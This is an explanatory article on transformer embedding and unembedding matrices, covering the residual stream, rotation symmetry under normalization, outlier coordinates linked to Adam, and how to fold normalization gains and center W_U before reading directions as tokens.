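# Embedding and Unembedding Matrices: Reading a Transformer's Internal Directions as Tokens

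## How a language model turns tokens into vectors and back

The embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix are the first and last large sets of weights in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The embedding matrix turns each piece of the input text into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The model's layers compute with these vectors, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into a score for each piece of text that could come next.

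Engineers care about the two matrices because they take up memory and computing time. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, use them to translate weights and internal states into words. The vectors inside a model are unlabeled lists of numbers, but the two matrices connect them to a list of readable strings. How far the translation can be trusted depends on what the matrices do during an ordinary run of the model.

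### From text to a first vector

A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens for the language model. Tokens come from a fixed list that the developers settle before training, and each may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. V is the number of tokens in the list. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, V is 50,257. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses this figure in a worked count of the model's parameters.

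Vocabularies have grown a good deal since then. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 model families, including Llama 2, with 32,000 vocabulary entries, and Llama 4, with 202,048. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Solar Open Technical Report* that a larger vocabulary generally compresses text better but needs a larger embedding table. They consider the added size negligible for models above 100 billion parameters.

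Each token has a number, its place in the vocabulary. For mathematical convenience, we write token i as a one-hot vector x with V entries, which has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. If the whole vocabulary were "cat", "dog" and "sat", "cat" would be (1, 0, 0).

The embedding matrix W_E has d rows and V columns, where d is the width of the model's internal vectors. Multiplying W_E by a token's one-hot vector selects one column, which is the token's starting vector. Real software looks the column up in a table instead of multiplying. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a blog post by an engineer on Anthropic's interpretability team, notes that the two operations are equivalent and that both views are worth keeping. A table lookup is the natural way to picture what happens to one token, and treating the embedding as a matrix makes it possible to multiply it with other matrices.

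Many papers transpose these matrices. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, lists W_E as V × d and the unembedding as d × V, with V = 50,304 and d = 512 for the small model Pythia-70m. In that convention, vectors are rows and multiply matrices from the left. The computation is the same, but a formula copied from one convention into the other will have its factors in the wrong order.

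### What the layers add

The column from W_E is the first value of the residual stream, the vector of d numbers that the model keeps and updates at each position in the text. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which set out much of the notation that later work uses. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes an update from it, and adds that update back to the stream. The value of the stream at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, written h.

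Made of Bugs compares the hidden state to an opaque data structure with two operations. A component can query it, which means taking the dot product with some fixed vector and getting a single number. Or a component can update it, which means adding a vector to it. No component can replace it outright. The last hidden state is therefore a plain sum:

h_final = W_E x + (everything the layers have added at this position)

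A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, clearing space for others.

A standard transformer layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their hidden states, and passes it through a matrix before adding it to the stream:

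output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV hⱼ

The weights Aᵢⱼ come from a softmax (explained below) over products of the form hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ. The d × d matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and another d × d matrix, W_OV, determines what it outputs from them. Both have low rank because a head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the hidden state with its own input vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Heads and neurons both read from and write to the stream through vectors of length d, so one can multiply any of these vectors by W_E or W_U.

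Some recent models work differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream with several parallel vectors per position instead of one. Before each layer, a learned map combines them into a single d-dimensional input, and another learned map mixes the parallel vectors as they pass to the next layer. As a result, earlier contributions no longer reach the end as a plain sum. According to a copy of Qwen's model card on the website Interfaze, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a second table in addition to W_E, with 20 million entries for pairs and triples of tokens, which enters at layer 2.

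### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state. Layer normalization, the version Elhage and colleagues describe, subtracts the average of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Every step is a fixed affine map except the division, which rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on the input.

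The model then applies the unembedding matrix W_U, which has V rows and d columns, to the normalized hidden state. Each row belongs to one token, and its dot product with that state is the token's logit, or raw score. At this stage, the model computes each logit from the same vector, independently of the other logits.

Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

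pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The model predicts the next token this way at every position. To generate text, a program samples a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it to the input, and runs the model again.

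Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released on 14 August 2026, is an example of current model sizes. Its model card lists 64 layers, *d* = 5,120 and *V* = 248,320.

| Object | Shape | In Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot input x | V | 248,320 |
| Embedding matrix W_E | d × V | 5,120 × 248,320 |
| Hidden state h | d | 5,120 |
| Unembedding matrix W_U | V × d | 248,320 × 5,120 |
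| Logits z | V | 248,320 |

A matrix of this size has about 1.27 billion entries. The input side copies 5,120 of them for each token. The output side uses all of them because every token in the vocabulary needs a score, which is why Kadav and colleagues treat the output matrix as a serious burden in small models. V is usually the same across a model family, while d grows with the size of the model. In the Qwen 3.5 line, V stays at 248,320 from the 0.8B to the 9B model while d rises from 1,024 to 4,096, according to the architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

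The first and last lines of the table above are the vectors whose entries can be read directly as tokens. Entry 1,000 of both the one-hot vector and the logit vector corresponds to token 1,000, and the tokenizer's list gives its string. The architecture fixes this correspondence, so nobody has to discover it. A few entries don't stand for any text. Park and colleagues count 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while Kadav and colleagues count 201,088 rows in the output matrix of its 20B version, a figure that includes reserved and padding entries. The d coordinates in between have no such list, and one could rotate them, along with every matrix that touches them, without changing any output.

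### A model with three tokens and two dimensions

A toy model small enough to calculate by hand shows how the two matrices work together. Its vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "sat", its width d is 2, and it has no layers or normalization.

| Token | Column of W_E | Row of W_U |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| sat | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |

Suppose the input is "cat". The lookup gives h = (1, 0). The dot products with the three rows of W_U are:

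- cat: (−1)(1) + (0)(0) = −1
- dog: (0)(1) + (−1)(0) = 0
- sat: (2)(1) + (2)(0) = 2

The exponentials of −1, 0 and 2 are about 0.37, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 8.76. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.04 for "cat", 0.11 for "dog" and 0.84 for "sat", so "sat" is the most likely next token.

Doing the same for the other two inputs amounts to multiplying the matrices together. The product W_U W_E has one column for each input token and one row for each possible next token. Here it is with the probabilities in brackets:

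| Next token | After "cat" | After "dog" | After "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −1 (0.04) | 0 (0.11) | 1 (0.50) |
| dog | 0 (0.11) | −1 (0.04) | 1 (0.50) |
| sat | 2 (0.84) | 2 (0.84) | −4 (0.003) |

The table maps strings to strings. The coordinates of the hidden state h no longer appear in it, so anyone can read it without knowing what each coordinate stands for.

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of model a zero-layer transformer. Without attention, it has no access to earlier words, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. The training loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a current token a, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each next token b equals its true frequency P(b | a). The ideal table entry is therefore log P(b | a), plus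 any constant shared by the whole column, since such a constant doesn't change the softmax output. In the toy table, that constant is about 2.17 for "cat", because the logit for "sat" is 2 and log 0.84 is about −0.17.

The table can reach this ideal only if d is large enough. With three tokens, two dimensions are just enough, because the free constant in each column can be chosen to make one row of the table zero, which leaves two rows to represent. For Qwen3.8-27B, the full table would have about 62 billion entries, but d is 5,120, so the product of the two matrices has rank at most 5,120 and can only approximate a general bigram table. Elhage and colleagues note the similarity to older word embeddings. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that many of those embeddings factorize a similar matrix of log-likelihoods.

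W_U turns the vector for "cat" into a prediction of the token that follows "cat". Despite the name "unembedding", it does not undo W_E, which would mean turning "cat" back into "cat". In the toy table, the lowest entry in every column is the one where a token follows itself. If the toy model reused the columns of W_E as the rows of W_U, as models with tied embeddings do, it would predict "cat" after "cat" with a probability of 0.67. A zero-layer model needs two different vectors for each token, one for the token as context and one for the token as prediction.

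### The direct path in deeper models

Layers do not remove the product W_U W_E. The final hidden state is a sum, so, leaving normalization aside, the logits are a sum too:

z = W_U W_E x + W_U (everything the layers have added)

The first term is the direct path, which carries a token's embedding along the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can only adjust bigram statistics. It no longer has to supply all of them, because heads and neurons can also predict common continuations. Training fits the direct path to whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Elhage and colleagues observe that it often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The final normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the whole hidden state, so the same entry of W_U W_E has a larger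 effect in some contexts than in others.

Multiplying out W_U W_E for a large model therefore probably won't give a table of bigram frequencies, because most of that knowledge seems to be stored in other weights. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that could reproduce bigram predictions when the rest were set to zero. They left the embedding, unembedding and normalization weights unchanged, so the direct path was always present. About 10 million additional weights were enough regardless of model size, and the largest share of them were in the first layer's MLP. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model.

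Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in untrained models, particularly after they inserted trained embeddings and unembeddings, so finding one is only weak evidence that training produced it. The match was poorer at random initialization. Their removal test gives stronger evidence that trained models rely on these subnetworks. Deleting the bigram weights from a trained model reduced its output to repetitions of one frequent token, while deleting the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across layers, had almost no effect.

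Language models also learn bigrams early in training. Chang and Bergen cite several studies in which models at first follow bigram frequencies too closely and later move away from them. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates the first gradient steps using formulas that include terms for how often one token comes after another, or after tokens similar to it.

The concentration in the first layer affects how far along the stream a hidden state still resembles its input. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states back to the input embeddings and forward to the final hidden states, then measured the typical angle by which each map rotates a vector. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raised the angle to the input embeddings from 0 to 56 degrees and lowered the angle to the final hidden states from 70.5 to 46 degrees. By this measure, after one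 of 36 layers, the vector at "cat" is closer to the final hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token, than to the column of W_E it started from.

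## Why the coordinates in between have no fixed meaning

The tokenizer's vocabulary assigns a token to each entry of the one-hot input and the logits, but not to the entries of a hidden state. Anyone who has the weights can rewrite them to use different coordinates for the residual stream, which changes the numbers in the hidden states but not the model's output for any input.

### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

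Let R be a d × d matrix with RᵀR = I. Mathematicians call such a matrix orthogonal. It rotates vectors, sometimes with a reflection, and keeps all lengths and angles the same. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole residual stream this way without changing a transformer's predictions, as long as the weights change to match. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, write the rule in a form that suits column vectors:

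- Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes RW. These are W_E and the output matrices of the attention heads and MLPs.
- Every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices, the input matrices of the MLPs, and W_U.

To prove this, we follow a hidden state through the model. For now, we assume that normalization only divides a vector by its length, n(h) = h / ‖h‖.

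1. The new embedding gives RW_E x, so the stream starts at Rh instead of h.
2. Rotation doesn't change length, so n(Rh) = R n(h).
3. A reading matrix now computes (WRᵀ)(R n(h)) = W n(h). Every query, key, value and neuron input is the same as before, and so are the attention weights and neuron activations that depend on them.
4. Where a component used to add u to the stream, it now adds Ru. The sum is Rh + Ru = R(h + u), which is the old hidden state, rotated.
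5. After the last layer, the logits are (W_U Rᵀ)(R n(h)) = W_U n(h).

Step 4 works only if the entire model uses the same R, since otherwise the two terms of the sum would be in different coordinates. Gong and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialized transformer with about a million parameters. Applying one shared rotation left the predicted probabilities essentially unchanged, while applying a separate random rotation to each matrix changed them noticeably.

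The three-token toy model has two coordinates, so its rotation is easy to follow. Turning everything by 45 degrees gives these vectors:

| Token | Column of W_E | After rotation | Row of W_U | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| sat | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

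After "cat", the hidden state is now (0.71, 0.71). Its dot products with the three rotated rows are still −1, 0 and 2, and the logits for the other two inputs are also unchanged.

Someone who tried to name the coordinates would name them differently in the two models. In the original model, the first coordinate is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so it looks like a "cat" coordinate. In the rotated model, the first coordinate is 0.71 for "cat", −0.71 for "dog" and 0 for "sat", so it looks like a contrast between the two animals. The second coordinate seems to separate the animals from the verb. Each interpretation fits its model's numbers, but the two models compute the same function.

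### Why only rotations work

A common version of the argument is broader. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) argues that because every component reads and writes through a linear map, one could apply any full-rank linear transformation to the stream and adjust the other matrices to compensate. This is true of the toy model, which has no normalization, but false for real transformers, because they normalize the stream.

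To see why, take an invertible matrix S, multiply the writing matrices by S and give the reading matrices its inverse. After normalization, a reading matrix effectively receives

S⁻¹ n(Sh) = h / ‖Sh‖

where the original model had h / ‖h‖. The direction is right, but the length is off by a factor of ‖h‖ / ‖Sh‖. This factor is the same for all inputs only if S stretches every vector equally, which means that S is an orthogonal matrix times a number.

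If the toy model normalized its hidden state and S doubled the first coordinate, the vector for "cat" would go from length 1 to length 2, halving its logits. The vector for "sat" would go from length 1.41 to 2.24, shrinking its logits to 63% of their original size. The probability of a second "sat" after "sat" would rise from about 0.014 to 0.051. No constant correction to W_U could correct the logits for both inputs. In a deep model, the same distortion would affect the inputs of every head and neuron.

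*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) also has to switch from invertible to orthogonal matrices in its proofs once it includes normalization. *DOTResize* (2025), which compresses models by merging coordinates, avoids the restriction to orthogonal matrices by splitting a general matrix into an orthogonal and a triangular factor. Only the orthogonal factor passes through the normalization.

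The stream's scale can also change. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced the RMSNorm method that many current models use, shows that rescaling the method's input does not change its output. One could therefore triple every writing matrix and leave the reading matrices alone without changing what the model computes. The number of coordinates can change too. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), a taller matrix with orthonormal columns can map the stream into a wider one without changing the function.

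Besides dividing, both RMSNorm and LayerNorm multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, called the gain. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates before it divides. These operations depend on the axes.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which symmetries remain if the gains stay in the normalization layers. In an RMSNorm model, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of each one separately, but generally nothing else, so coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Continuous rotations would require two coordinates to have the same gain in every normalization layer, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. In a LayerNorm model, one can reorder the coordinates but can only flip all their signs together. When Sweeney flipped signs independently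 in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the logits changed by 105.8. Permitted relabelings of seven other models changed their logits by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

Mean subtraction alone is a milder restriction. Leaving the gains aside, van Nierop (2024) finds in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that LayerNorm still permits every rotation that keeps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. His formula gives these rotations 293,761 free parameters for GPT-2's 768 coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same all-ones direction as the obstacle to arbitrary rotations.

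Both obstacles disappear because the gain and the mean subtraction are linear. If the gains form a diagonal matrix G, a reading matrix W computes W G n(h), so one can replace W with WG and drop the gain. Subtracting the mean multiplies by I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the all-ones vector, and one can apply that matrix to everything that writes to the stream. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models to bare RMSNorm this way, without changing their outputs, and then rotate them. The gains therefore single out axes only in how the model is stored, since the same function can be computed without them.

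### What a rotation leaves unchanged

If two sets of weights give the same outputs for every possible text, a quantity that differs between them can't have a meaning that follows from what the model computes. Quantities that stay the same can. They include:

- the angles between hidden states, and their lengths relative to each other
- the angles and relative lengths of the columns of W_E
- the product W_U h, for a hidden state at any layer
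- products that begin and end with tokens, such as W_U W_E
- the dot product of a hidden state with any vector that rotates along with it, such as the input weights of a neuron

The products also survive when there is an attention head in the middle. Rotation turns W_OV into R W_OV Rᵀ, and then

(W_U Rᵀ)(R W_OV Rᵀ)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E

because each RᵀR in the chain is the identity. The same cancellation works for W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E. The value of coordinate 17, the identity of the largest coordinate and the number of coordinates near zero all change.

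This list depends on the restriction to orthogonal maps. If any invertible map S were allowed, the angle between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" would also be arbitrary, because a suitable S could turn any acute angle into a right angle. Only products of a reading vector with a writing vector would be safe to interpret.

Deleting combinations of stored coordinates can damage a model much less than deleting single coordinates. As a baseline, Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms. After only a few deletions, perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose into the thousands. Their own method rotates the stream at each block onto its principal components, which are combinations of many coordinates, and deletes those along which the hidden states vary least. Because the blocks need different rotations, the method adds a matrix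 to each skip connection to convert between them. With 25% slicing, the perplexity of Llama 2 70B rose from 3.32 to 4.60.

### Outlier coordinates in trained models

The symmetry shows that a transformer doesn't need meaningful coordinates, but training could still produce them. Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or the training singles out its axes, so that individual coordinates may carry meaning. Tim Dettmers found signs of such a basis in large transformers, where a few coordinates of the residual stream reached values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

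This is hard to reconcile with arbitrary axes. A feature that points in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its length to each coordinate, or about 3% when d = 1,280. To contribute 6 to a typical coordinate, the feature would need a length of about 215, and it would then contribute values of similar size to most of the other coordinates too.

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and d = 1,280. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates that ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, or roughly 2 to 5%, and the number grew from earlier to later layers.

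Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it grows when a few values are far larger than the rest. They calculated it across the d coordinates of each hidden state and averaged the results over many tokens. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of almost 1,280.

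Without a privileged basis, we expect a kurtosis of 3, the value for a Gaussian, because the coordinates of a random direction look Gaussian. The standard way to sample a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescale the result, which works because this distribution is the same in every direction. If each feature points in a random direction, the hidden state is a weighted sum of such vectors, and a sum of Gaussians is also Gaussian. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, since the features might lie along the axes and have Gaussian values. Elhage and colleagues consider this less likely because they expect most features to be inactive most of the time.

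The model's hidden states had kurtosis far above 3. Applying a random rotation to them lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, as expected from the argument.

They then tested possible causes of the outliers. To rule out LayerNorm, they trained a model whose normalization didn't subtract the mean and had one shared gain instead of one per coordinate. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

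Limited numerical precision was another possible reason for the model to favor particular coordinates. Computers round each number separately, so it could help to keep large and small features in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by taking the trained model with the shared gain and multiplying a random rotation R into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, and the average increase was much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. This tests the symmetry in a trained model with real rounding errors, and shows that the model doesn't need its original axes to make predictions.

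Rounding could still have mattered during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, all the layers used one set of coordinates and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

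In the shared-rotation model, the outliers had moved to the coordinates that all the layers shared. In those coordinates, the hidden states just before the MLPs had tails about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. The model with independent rotations had only small tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers thus seem to develop when many layers train in the same coordinates, and a model can do equally well without them. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong but not conclusive evidence against the precision hypothesis.

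### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train most large language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the negative gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large gradients.

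Suppose two weights have the gradient (2, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it moves along (1, 1), apart from the sign and the learning rate. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step is (1.41, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the first one. SGD moves along (2, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

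Elhage and colleagues did not conclusively attribute the outliers to Adam. A later experiment directly compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter model on synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison is practical only for small models. The result is good evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this model. It doesn't show which part of Adam's calculation turned a dependence on coordinates into outliers, or rule out other contributing causes in models thousands of times larger.

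Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs still does not affect Adam, and these are the same changes that Sweeney found compatible with RMSNorm gains.

Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair initially computed the same function, but the query and key coordinates in each head of one model were rotated relative to the other's. After one step of Adam, the two models differed by four orders of magnitude more than a pair separated by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under SGD, the two models stayed equivalent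 up to rounding error. They also did so under a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number, so Adam's per-weight scaling causes the divergence. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but it doesn't explain how outliers form in the residual stream, because its rotations act only inside attention heads.

The stored axes may not be good for training. Gong and colleagues' ARO method rotates each gradient matrix into new coordinates before applying a coordinate-wise rule, and in their own benchmarks it was 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficient as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. But Singh cites work in which Adam trained transformers worse after random rotations of the parameter space. Such rotations can mix weights that a rotation of the residual stream would keep separate, which might explain why Elhage and colleagues did not see the same effect.

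According to Singh's analysis, some developers have begun to replace Adam with Muon, an optimizer whose updates rotate along with the weights. If Adam causes the outliers, they should be weaker in models trained with Muon. But they may not disappear. Gong and colleagues point out that developers often keep Adam-style updates for the embedding and unembedding matrices, which both use the coordinates of the residual stream.

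### Why an outlier coordinate is not a label

A researcher can infer from an unusually large coordinate that training treated its axis differently from the others, but not what the axis stands for. To connect outlier coordinate 400 of a hidden state to tokens, they would have to look at column 400 of W_U, which holds that coordinate's effect on every logit. They can calculate the same effects for any direction in the stream by multiplying W_U by it, whether or not the direction lies along an axis.

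A coordinate's index also doesn't reliably identify it across models. Sweeney found that 96 to 100% of coordinates kept their positions in models fine-tuned from the same base model. Between separately trained models (Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and two versions of TinyLlama), no relabeling of the full residual stream passed a test on held-out data, and only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates had stable counterparts. A finding about coordinate 400 may therefore hold for fine-tuned versions of the same model, but there is no reason to expect it at coordinate 400 in a model from a different training run.

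Engineers also remove outliers on purpose when they store numbers with only 4 bits, because a few extreme values stretch the range that those bits have to cover. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the rotation symmetry to spread the outliers over many coordinates before rounding. Apart from the effects of rounding, the rotated model makes the same predictions, so those predictions don't depend on particular coordinates having outliers.

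Researchers can also look for special directions that don't depend on the axes. Guda (2026) starts from the row of W_U for the token that a model is about to predict, and sorts the remaining directions of the stream by how much they vary between prompts. Because the row rotates with the hidden states, any structure around it passes the test of invariance. Guda reports that this row lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction would be about 89 degrees from any given axis, so these large angles are less surprising than they seem. His interventions are more informative. Scrambling the most variable directions changed the generated text after about one token on average, while scrambling random directions took about 23 tokens to have an effect.

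### Other places with fixed axes

Rotation does not affect every set of numbers inside a transformer, so we can't conclude that W_E and W_U are its only readable interface.

The neurons of an MLP have their own axes, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a single number, and this step does not commute with rotation. For example, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so two neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If one first rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. One therefore can't mix neurons the way one can mix coordinates of the stream. One can still reorder them, which van Nierop overlooks in concluding that no change of coordinates is possible here. *GradMetaNet* (2025) lists permutations of the neurons among its symmetries and notes that ReLU also allows rescaling, since one can double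 a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights.

A neuron's activation is therefore well defined and stays the same under any rotation of the stream. But the neuron has no name, so researchers have to work out what it responds to by collecting the texts that activate it or by multiplying its output vector by W_U. It may respond to more than one concept.

Attention patterns have both fixed axes and labels. The weight Aᵢⱼ measures how strongly a head at position i draws on position j, and each position corresponds to a token in the input. We can therefore see, without using W_E or W_U, that a head at "sat" attends mostly to "cat". But the labels refer to positions in one particular text, not to vocabulary entries. They also don't show what the head takes from a position, because the hidden state at "cat" may already contain information from earlier words.

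The query and key vectors that produce the attention pattern are even less readable than the residual stream. A head uses only their dot products, so *GradMetaNet* notes that any invertible change to the query coordinates can be canceled by a matching change to the keys. This assumes nothing else in the head acts on those coordinates. Singh, for instance, had to remove an extra normalization of queries and keys to make the symmetry exact.

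| Numbers in the model | Changes that leave the outputs the same | Labels on the axes |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot input and logits | None, once the tokenizer is fixed | Tokens of the vocabulary |
| Hidden state | Rotations, after moving gain and mean subtraction into other matrices | None |
| Queries and keys of a head | Any invertible map, if nothing else acts on them | None |
| MLP neurons | Reordering, and rescaling with ReLU | None |
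| Attention pattern | None | Positions in the text |

W_E and W_U are therefore the only matrices in a standard transformer with an axis indexed by the vocabulary. To turn the unlabeled coordinates of a hidden state, a neuron's output vector or any other direction in the residual stream into a list of tokens, we multiply by one of these matrices.

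## Preparing the two matrices for use

A model's stored weights need some preparation before this multiplication gives a trustworthy list of tokens. The final normalization has learned weights that affect every logit but are not part of W_U. The rows of W_U share a component that has no effect on the predictions. Some models use the same weights for W_E and W_U. Nearly every vocabulary also includes tokens that hardly ever appeared in the training data, so their vectors mean little.

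### Folding the final normalization into W_U

Multiplying a hidden state by the stored W_U leaves out the gain of the final normalization. This can change the order of the tokens.

Suppose the toy model ends with an RMSNorm whose gain is 2 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and the hidden state is (1, −1). The hidden state's root mean square is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and multiplying by the gain gives (2, −1).

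| Token | Stored row | Logit without the gain | Row after folding | Correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (−1, 0) | −1 | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| dog | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 |
| sat | (2, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) | 2 |

Without the gain, "dog" ranks first, but the model predicts "sat". Researchers correct the ranking for every hidden state at once by multiplying each column of W_U by the gain of its coordinate, which they call folding.

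LayerNorm needs two more steps, because it also subtracts the average coordinate and adds a learned constant b. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, derive the general rule. If w is a token's row and g the vector of gains, the folded row and the logit are

u = P(g ⊙ w)

z = uᵀh / σ(h) + wᵀb

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, P subtracts a vector's average from each of its coordinates, and σ(h) is the size the normalization divides by. Multiplying by the gain must come before subtracting the average. For RMSNorm, P does nothing and b is zero. The term wᵀb is the same for every input, so it belongs in a full logit but not in a measurement of one direction's contribution.

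W_E has no gain to fold in, because the first normalization comes after it. A normalization's gain belongs in the weights that read the stream through it. For example, before multiplying a neuron's input weights by W_E, one folds the gain of the normalization before that neuron into those weights, as *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) does. In a LayerNorm model, it also makes sense to subtract each column's average from that column of W_E, since LayerNorm removes it before any later component reads the stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) subtracts the average from everything that writes to the stream, so that a vector's length reflects only what other components can receive.

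No fixed matrix can absorb the division by σ(h), because σ(h) depends on the input. But σ(h) is a single number at each position, so dividing by it scales all the folded dot products equally and keeps their order. The division does affect probabilities and comparisons between positions, so researchers who need those can take σ from a run of the model, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) does.

### Subtracting the average row of W_U

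Adding the same vector c to every row of W_U adds cᵀh to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The model's predictions therefore determine the rows only up to a shared vector. The usual choice is to subtract the mean row from every row, so that the rows average to zero. This mean is taken over the V rows, whereas the operation P above averages the d coordinates within one row.

In the original toy model, the mean row is (0.33, 0.33). Subtracting it from every row changes the logits after "cat" from −1, 0 and 2 to −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67, but the probabilities are still 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. *The Hydra Effect* subtracts the mean from the logits instead of from the matrix, which gives the same numbers.

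Centering doesn't change the order of the logits, but it makes their signs meaningful. A positive value now means that the vector raises the token's logit by more than the vocabulary average. Before centering, a token could have a positive logit even if most other tokens had higher ones.

Centering does change cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The stored rows for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0, while their centered rows have a cosine of 0.47. Adding the same vector to all the uncentered rows could give these two almost any cosine, so only the centered value is worth interpreting. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) centers W_U to remove this arbitrary shared vector from comparisons between weights.

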